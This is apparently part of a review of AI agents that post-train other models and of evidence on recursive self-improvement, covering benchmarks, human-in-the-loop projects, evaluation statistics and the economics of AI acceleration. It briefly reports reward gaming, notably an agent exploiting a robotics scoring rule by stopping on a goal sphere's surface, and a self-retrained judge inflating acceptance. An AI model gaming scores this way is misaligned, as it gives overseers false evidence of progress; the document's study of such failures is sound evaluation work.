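An agent may fail because it chooses poor data or because it mishandles the training code. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIBench-Data*, separated these two causes by holding constant the training method, the software that runs the model and the evaluation. The agent could change only the training examples and a short list of settings. All six benchmarks were text-only, covering software repair, command-line work, science and mathematics.

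Four agents each tried to improve Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, a model not yet tuned to follow instructions, with up to 16 hours and $500 of training. They could use Claude Opus 4.8 to write worked examples for the model. The table gives the starting score and the lowest and highest final scores among the four agents, in percent.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 12.0 | 33.0 | 46.0 |
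| SWE-bench Multilingual (software) | 7.0 | 5.0 | 22.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 1.1 | 5.6 | 20.2 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 30.0 | 33.3 | 53.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 61.0 | 52.0 | 65.0 |

Agents beat the starting model in 20 of 24 cases, a far better record than in MMPostTrainBench. The fixed training method may have helped, but the starting model was also much easier to improve. An untuned model has a lot to learn from a stronger model's examples, particularly about using tools. On science questions, where the starting model already scored 61%, two of the four agents made it worse. The agents also chose their final models using the same tasks used for the final scores, whereas Liu and colleagues kept the two separate.

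The choice of training examples could make a large difference. Claude Sonnet 5 scored no higher than 15% on AIME for eight attempts, then changed its data strategy and reached 55%. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol found that the model needed to learn how to finish a task as well as how to repair the code. Invented examples of finishing lowered the score from 8% to 7%, while examples of real submissions raised it to 9%. Differences this small are uncertain on 100 tasks.

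Meng and colleagues emphasize that agents make discoveries but don't improve steadily. A later attempt beat the first in 14 of 24 runs. Of the 23 runs that continued after their best attempt, 18 ended on a lower score and 5 on the same score. The second result is partly true by definition, since no attempt after the best one can beat it. The first result is also weaker evidence of improvement than it appears, because if an agent made four attempts of equal quality, luck alone would make a later attempt the best in three runs out of four.

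In a smaller experiment that comes closer to self-improvement, an agent running on Kimi K2.6 had to improve another copy of Kimi K2.6 on SWE-bench Pro, again with examples from Claude Opus 4.8. Its first evaluated attempt scored 8% because a conversion program had dropped the results of tool calls from the training data. The agent found and fixed the fault, which raised the score to 21%, still below the untrained model's 33%.

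The agent then trained the model for one step on a single 39-token example, with a negligible learning rate, to test whether training itself was lowering the score. The almost unchanged model scored 22%, 11 points below the starting model, and the agent submitted it. Meng and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the strength of the starting model and the agent's limited ability to find better data. But because the score fell this much after almost no training, part of the loss may come from how the test ran adapted models, or from chance.

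### ABot-ER: an agent that requests data

Developers have reported better results from loops that give the agent less freedom. *ABot-ER* (2026) describes a nine-billion-parameter model that answers questions for robots, such as where an object is, whether an action succeeded, what to do next and which point to grasp. A coding agent studied the model's errors, suggested their cause and requested new training data. Experts reviewed its diagnoses in the early rounds and turned their judgments into rules for later ones. People also set the quotas for each kind of data, and ordinary programs checked every dataset before training.

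Adding more examples may not be enough if their labels are faulty, as one diagnosis showed. The model was poor at pointing to objects, so the developers raised the share of pointing examples. Its average pointing score rose, but on one test its score still swung between 8.58% and 53.75% during a single training run. The labels turned out to use three incompatible coordinate formats, and some marked the end of a hand's movement instead of the target. After the developers corrected both faults, the score on that test stayed between 64.54% and 68.00%.

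The loop also produced a false success in the third round, when the model was reported to score 100% on EB-ALFRED, a test of planning household tasks in a simulator. Scores on two similar tests had not improved, which triggered an audit. The audit found that a program had written the summary when only 12 of the 300 trials were complete, and all 12 had succeeded. The correct score was 27%, but even that was not valid because the training data contained official test solutions. The developers removed 23,565 records and restarted training from the original model.

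The finished model, ABot-ER, averaged 58.83 on twelve benchmarks, against 51.02 for the best of nine public models. Those benchmarks had guided the diagnoses and the choice of the final model, and part of the training data came from their training sections. The public models did not necessarily have the same preparation, so the comparison favours ABot-ER.

The developers also checked whether six rounds of training were necessary. A model trained once on the final dataset averaged 60.00. The model trained through all six rounds averaged 60.09, with five times as much of this later training. It was better at interactive planning and worse at answering questions. The loop may have been useful for finding and correcting the data, but training repeatedly on successive versions barely raised the average.

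### Cura 1T: a person decides what to keep

*Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical model that the company Actava AI built from Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters. An AI research agent plans each round, runs the training, studies the failures and writes new examples with help from stronger models and retrieved documents. A person approves the plan before training and decides afterwards whether to keep the result.

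People rejected several rounds. On MedXpertQA, which has expert medical questions with and without images, the starting model scored 56.9%. Two rounds of corrected reasoning examples lowered the score to 54.1% and 54.5%, because the model lacked facts as well as reasoning skills. Adding medical knowledge, along with questions the model could already answer, raised the score to 60.3%. After a later round, the model wrote answers so long that it often failed to finish them, and the score fell to 44.0%. The reviewer went back to the previous version after each failed round.

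A person can also reject a model whose average score has improved. One round raised the score on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians, from 0.503 to 0.601. But the model had started to get some questions wrong that it used to answer correctly. For example, it dropped the last digit of the billing code for sciatica on an unspecified side. The reviewer rejected the round, and a version with cleaner data reached 0.634.

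The released model was trained on the combined data from all the separate loops. It scored higher than the starting model on every medical benchmark, rising from 67.2% to 72.2% on MedXpertQA's image questions. Chen and colleagues also report that it kept its general abilities in mathematics, science and tool use, which they had not tested to guide the loop. The medical scores are less independent evidence because the team had used them to decide whether to keep each round. The team did not test how much the loop contributed, citing the cost of training such a large model. One recorded improvement, from 96.7% to 97.3% on a test of medical-record tasks, came in a round where the only listed change was a fix to the test software.

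### APT: writing the next set of prompts

*APT* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides better comparisons. Its system trains image generators, and the agents write only tests and training prompts. People fixed the reinforcement learning method and the number of training steps.

Before training, one agent writes 2,609 prompts, each with a checklist. For a picture of two cream-coloured puppies on a steel table, the checklist covers whether there are exactly two, whether they are cream-coloured and whether they are side by side. In each round, the image generator draws pictures for 120 of these prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini checks them against the checklists. Another agent looks for patterns in the failures and writes 480 new training prompts, most of them targeting the generator's weaknesses. The reward for a picture is the share of its checklist items that GPT-4.1-mini marks as met.

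Zhang and colleagues trained four image generators this way and compared each with a version trained on prompts written by experts. The table shows the average over five public benchmarks, none of which supplied training prompts.

| Image generator | Starting model | Experts' prompts | APT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | 57.06 | 68.61 | 71.26 |
| SD3.5-Medium | 48.34 | 55.94 | 57.92 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 47.11 | 52.32 | 57.81 |
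| LongCat-Image | 55.92 | 64.05 | 67.72 |

APT did better than the experts' prompts for all four, but those prompts still produced most of the gain for three of them. Both versions used the same kind of checklist and reward, so much of the improvement probably came from GPT-4.1-mini's judgments and the training method.

When the agent kept writing prompts for Lens but never diagnosed the updated model, the average was 70.34 instead of 71.26, so repeated diagnosis accounted for less than one point of a 14-point gain. Prompts written for one generator also worked slightly less well for another, which supports the idea that the data should match the model's weaknesses.

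### Freedom, money and who reports the result

The five projects gave agents very different amounts of control.

| Project | What the agent decided | What people fixed or decided | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMPostTrainBench | Data, training code, model to submit | Starting model, tests, budget | Benchmark's makers |
| RSIBench-Data | Data, some settings, when to stop | Training method, tests, budget | Benchmark's makers |
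| ABot-ER | Causes of errors, data to request | Data quotas, checking rules, tests | Developers |
| Cura 1T | Plans, new examples, data mixture | Approval of plans, models to keep | Developers |
| APT | Test prompts, training prompts | Training method, reward, number of steps | Developers |

The agents with the most freedom had the worst results, but nobody has tested whether freedom was the reason. Developers could use more compute than the agents in the benchmarks and could repeat failed rounds. ABot-ER's two final training stages took about 826 GPU-hours, while a full run in MMPostTrainBench was allotted 192. Developers also have a finished model to promote and might not have reported a project that failed, whereas the benchmarks included failures in their averages or counts.

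A touch laboratory could still adopt the precautions that take little effort. It could let the agent propose data while a fixed program runs the training, keep the starting model unless a candidate beats it on separate data, and test the model on images and text after every round. It should also check the answer key for imbalances like the one in JointAVBench. If 90% of the test objects were hard, an agent could get a high score by training the model to always answer "hard", without improving its sense of touch.

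### What the laboratories' own figures measure

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It also found no sustained doubling in the pace of development. In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still setting the priorities. These reports describe how the companies divide up their work. They don't include a comparison of a multimodal model before and after an agent has trained it, or a count of the abilities it lost, so a laboratory can't use them to judge whether an agent would improve its touch model.

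## Judging whether the loop worked and whether gains compound

The touch laboratory has to judge its loop from its own measurements. A higher score may mean that the model has learned touch, but a leaked test, longer training, luck or a lenient judge can also raise it. The laboratory needs a separate check for each of these other causes before it can ask whether each round makes the next one more productive.

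### A test procedure for the touch model

Suppose the model has to judge from a photograph and a touch recording whether an object is hard or soft. Before the first round, the laboratory sets some objects aside for the final test and seals the answers. It should keep every recording of those objects out of training, because a second press on the same jumper is nearly a copy of the first. Nobody may use the sealed objects to choose training data, settings or which version of the model to keep. In MMPostTrainBench, Liu and colleagues enforced a similar rule by running the final test in a separate software container.

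A sealed test exposes memorized answers only if its contents are kept out of all the material used to produce the training data. *RSI-Prime* (2026) describes a language model that learned to train other models. It raised a small text model's average score on a set of benchmarks from 15.49 to 48.24. The paper discloses that the training corpus contained material related to HumanEval, a programming test in that set, so the HumanEval result is weaker evidence than the others.

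Next, the laboratory trains a control, a copy of the starting model that gets the same computing power but additional ordinary data, such as captioned photographs, instead of the self-made touch labels. If the starting model scores 70%, the control 75% and the loop's model 82%, the loop accounts for 7 points of the gain, not all 12. In their work on robot skills, Bai and colleagues call a gain self-improvement only if a control shows what the gain is relative to. The laboratory trains a second control on the same touch labels, shuffled between recordings. Any improvement in this control comes from practice with the question format, because the labels no longer match what the sensor recorded.

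The earlier check for ignored inputs, which shuffles the touch recordings between objects, is useful here too because it can show when a model is answering from the photograph. It is more reliable than removing the recordings, since a model that was always given a recording may do badly simply because one is missing.

The shuffled score needs a baseline because some shuffled recordings will still match by chance. If 60% of the objects are hard, a randomly chosen recording will match the object's hardness 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so a model that relied only on touch and never misread it would score 52%.

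A more specific test swaps in chosen touch recordings. If the laboratory pairs the photograph of the wax pear with the touch recording of the ripe one, the model's answer should change from hard to soft. Replacing a recording with one of an equally soft object should not change the answer. If it does, the model is probably responding to something irrelevant, such as the angle of the robot's finger.

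The next tests use images and text to check whether the model's earlier abilities have been damaged. The laboratory should compare each version with the original model, not just the previous version, because a loss of half a point per round is too small to notice but adds up to five points after ten rounds.

In every round, people also handle a random sample of the objects and check the labels, without knowing which round each label came from. This exposes labels that get worse while the model becomes more confident. If people checked 200 labels at the start and 200 at the end, a fall in accuracy as large as VisPlay's, from 72% to 61%, would be about 2.3 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. With 50 labels each time, it would be only 1.2 times, and the laboratory could easily dismiss the fall as chance.

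Descriptions of texture have no single right answer, so a person or model has to judge them. If the judge is a model, the laboratory should not retrain it along with the touch model. In their audit of self-improvement studies, Chen and colleagues describe a case in which a model's own judge went from accepting 72% of answers to accepting 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors.

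Chen and colleagues also calculate how much a shared bias distorts the result. Suppose the loop's judge overrates the last model's answers by Δb more than it overrates the first model's. Another judge that shares a fraction λ of this bias will overstate the true gain by λΔb. In the case above, Δb was 22 points and the true gain was zero, so a judge with λ = 0.5 would have reported a gain of 11 points.

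Keeping the judge fixed makes scores comparable across rounds, but the agent can still exploit flaws in the scoring rule. In a robotics loop from the same audit, the agent made changes that passed trials on fresh scenes, yet the robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. The scoring rule used a sphere around the goal, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on its surface. The touch laboratory should therefore compare its judge's verdicts with force readings and human judgments in every round.

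### Luck and the best candidate

A sealed test with a sound judge still has a limited number of questions. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n questions, the score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 42% accuracy on 558 questions, this is about 2.1 percentage points.

Suppose the laboratory trains 16 equally good candidates, tests them on those questions and reports the highest score. If their errors are independent, the highest score will on average be 1.77 standard errors, or about 3.7 points, above the candidates' true accuracy. The laboratory would report nearly 46% for a model whose accuracy is 42%.

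Selection can make even a useless loop look productive. Chen and colleagues consider a loop in which none of the proposed changes helps, but the loop accepts any change that scores higher than the current version. After 99 proposals, it will have accepted about four on average. The measured score is expected to rise by 2.5 standard errors, or 5.2 points on the test above, while the expected true gain is zero.

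*Athanor* (Chen et al., 2026) gives evidence of this effect. Four AI agents spent 104 hours training a small language model, and 23 of the best candidates later went through further tests with different random choices. For 19 of the 23, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. Without selection, that would happen only about half the time. The agents had access to one set of tests, and the researchers kept a second set that the agents never saw.

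Candidates trained from the same model usually share many mistakes, so their errors are not independent. A paired comparison takes advantage of this. Both models answer the same questions, and the laboratory looks only at those where one is right and the other wrong. If the new model alone is right on b questions and the old model alone is right on c, the gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

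√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Heakl and colleagues found that training changed 7.82% of the smallest VQS model's benchmark answers, which would be about 44 answers on a 558-question test. If 30 of these changed from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong, the gain would be 2.9 percentage points with a standard error of 1.2, so it would be unlikely to be chance. If the laboratory treated the scores before and after training as unrelated, the standard error would be 3.0 and the same gain would look like noise.

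Even with pairing, choosing the highest scorer inflates the winning score. If the 16 candidates differed from one another only as much as these two models do, the highest score would still be about 1.5 points too high on average. The laboratory can fix this by choosing the winner on one sealed set and testing only that model on a second, where its earlier luck doesn't help. The second set should contain new questions, since splitting the original 558 in half would raise the standard error to almost 3 points. The second set also works only once, because a laboratory that reuses it to choose between later versions is selecting on luck again.

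Many researchers don't take these precautions. Chen and colleagues found that 60% of the 90 studies of self-described recursive systems tested the final system on tasks not used in selection. An AI assistant did much of the classification for that figure, and the share was 45% in a random sample that people checked. Only 37% of the 90 studies compared the loop with an alternative on the same budget. Only 22% tested the results of two or more complete runs, though a single run can't show whether the loop would succeed again.

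### Do the gains compound?

Gains can add up without compounding. A loop that gains two points every round keeps improving, but its rate of improvement stays the same. The laboratory checks for compounding by comparing each round's gain with the previous round's.

Let g₁ be the gain in the first round, and suppose each later gain is at most r times the previous one, with r below 1. The total gain can then never exceed

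g₁(1 + r + r² + …) = g₁/(1 − r).

If the first round adds 6 points and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain will never exceed 12 points.

ECG-RSI, an electrocardiogram loop in the audit by Chen and colleagues, fits this pattern well. On tests from outside the loop, it gained 13.07 points in its first round, 3.01 in its second and 0.38 in its third. The second gain was 23% of the first, and the third was 13% of the second. If each later gain were at most 23% of the one before, the total gain could not pass 17.0 points, and the loop had already reached 16.5. Scores on three of the seven benchmarks fell in the last round.

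VQS behaved differently. Heakl and colleagues ran three cycles on their smallest model and measured its average gain over ten benchmarks.

| Cycle | Total gain over the starting model | Gain added by the cycle | Ratio to the previous gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.18 | 3.18 | – |
| 2 | 3.41 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 3.84 | 0.43 | 1.87 |

After two cycles, a constant ratio of 0.07 would have implied a limit of 3.43 points. The third cycle exceeded that limit, so the ratio was not constant, and these figures don't establish a limit.

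But these results are not good evidence of compounding either. The first cycle produced 83% of the total gain, and the third added 0.20 points more than the second. If chance shifted each cycle's average score by just 0.1 points, the difference between the last two gains would have a standard error of 0.24 points, larger than the difference itself. The evidence for improvement is stronger than the evidence for acceleration, because nine of the ten benchmarks rose in every cycle.

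The recipe also changed after the first cycle. Heakl and colleagues wrote new questions about the same images, added them to the old ones, and gave the most weight to questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. Each cycle also added 96 training steps. Training a model for those extra steps on the first cycle's questions would show how much of the later gain came from the new questions.

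The limit g₁/(1 − r) assumes that the ratio r stays constant, but new recordings, a better encoder or a better recipe can change it. VILA²'s scores, for example, rose again after its developers added labels based on 3D data. Whether gains seem to shrink also depends on the scale used. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70% and then to 78%, the gain falls from 10 points to 8. But the first round removes 25% of the remaining mistakes and the second removes 27%, so by that measure the loop improves slightly.

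Even clearly growing gains would not prove that the improvement procedure had become better, because each round starts from a different model. Chen and colleagues give an example of two starting models that both score zero, but any procedure would raise the first model's score by 0.1 and the second's by 0.8. A loop that moved from the first model to the second would seem to have become eight times as productive, even though its procedure had not changed.

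The controlled comparison in Zhou and colleagues' definition of recursive self-improvement avoids this problem because both procedures start from the same model. In MetaRSI, one of the few systems to pass such a test, the original procedure added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. In AIDE², an agent the system discovered and one that people designed ended at almost identical scores, 0.780 and 0.782, and the system's developers called the result inconclusive. Showing that gains compound would require several such tests over successive rounds, with the later procedure's advantage growing each time. The touch laboratory could start by training two copies of the original model, one with its first labelling procedure and the other with its fifth.

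### Could such loops sustain an acceleration?

The same question applies to AI research as a whole, where better models help researchers build the next ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this feedback would cause a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or computing power. In the version of their model that they compare with data, the condition is

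e₁ × e₂ × e₃ > 1.

Here e₁ is the long-run growth in algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in research effort. Algorithms are more efficient when training a model of a given ability takes less computing power. The second term, e₂, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The third, e₃, is how much the index rises for a given gain in efficiency.

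Cunningham and colleagues set e₁ at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate e₃ at 6.5, so a 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. The loop would sustain itself only if those 0.065 points raised research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. They took a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and spread that gain over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the loop's true strength even further below the threshold. But they also think the loop is getting stronger, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

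A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. A fourfold increase over 16 points gives a loop strength of about 0.56. If the three terms stayed constant, the same geometric series would apply, and the loop would multiply the growth from outside inputs by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. Growth would not keep accelerating by itself.

People who expect the loop to strengthen can point to recent trends in software. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Both companies were describing their own work, and the OpenAI figure measures how much the models were used, not what the work produced.

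*A-Evolve-Training* (2026) demonstrates this more directly. Its system ran four rounds of training on a 30-billion-parameter model without human involvement and finished within one point of the best human entry on the same benchmark. The paper cautions that this result covers only one model and one benchmark, and that there were limits on what the system could try. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that improvement can come from training data and from many AI agents dividing up the work, as well as from better code and designs. It considers an "explosive" transition possible, particularly if systems can improve a wide range of their abilities with full autonomy.

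Sceptics argue that a loop needs more than better software. Peter Bentley, who also calls for real-world tests, told Live Science that programs have refined themselves through feedback for decades. He thinks the research needed to create a more powerful successor is harder and still depends on human expertise. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If experiments remain this important, faster thinking alone may not help much. Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to show their benefits, and good data may run short.

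*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses one model to weigh the boost that better AI gives to research against the growing difficulty of further progress. The model also includes the delay before an improvement makes research more productive. Physical testing would lengthen that delay in a loop that learns touch, because better software doesn't let a robot press objects faster.

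Much of the dispute depends on which abilities people have in mind. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Progress on narrow abilities could accelerate while a lack of data delays progress on broad ones. Almost all the evidence for a strengthening loop concerns narrow abilities. The objections about physical testing are most convincing for abilities like touch, but they don't rule out an acceleration in software.

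Suppose one round of the touch loop takes ten days, five for the robot to press objects and five for labelling and training. If AI makes labelling and training 100 times as fast, the round still takes just over five days. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". It ends when the part that AI has not sped up becomes the bottleneck. They also describe how better AI can overcome some bottlenecks more slowly, by bringing in more money to spend on computing power and data. For touch, that money could buy more robots.

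To narrow the uncertainty, Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running models. They also propose randomized trials to measure how much a more capable model increases researchers' productivity. The results would replace the self-reported figure behind their estimate of 9%.
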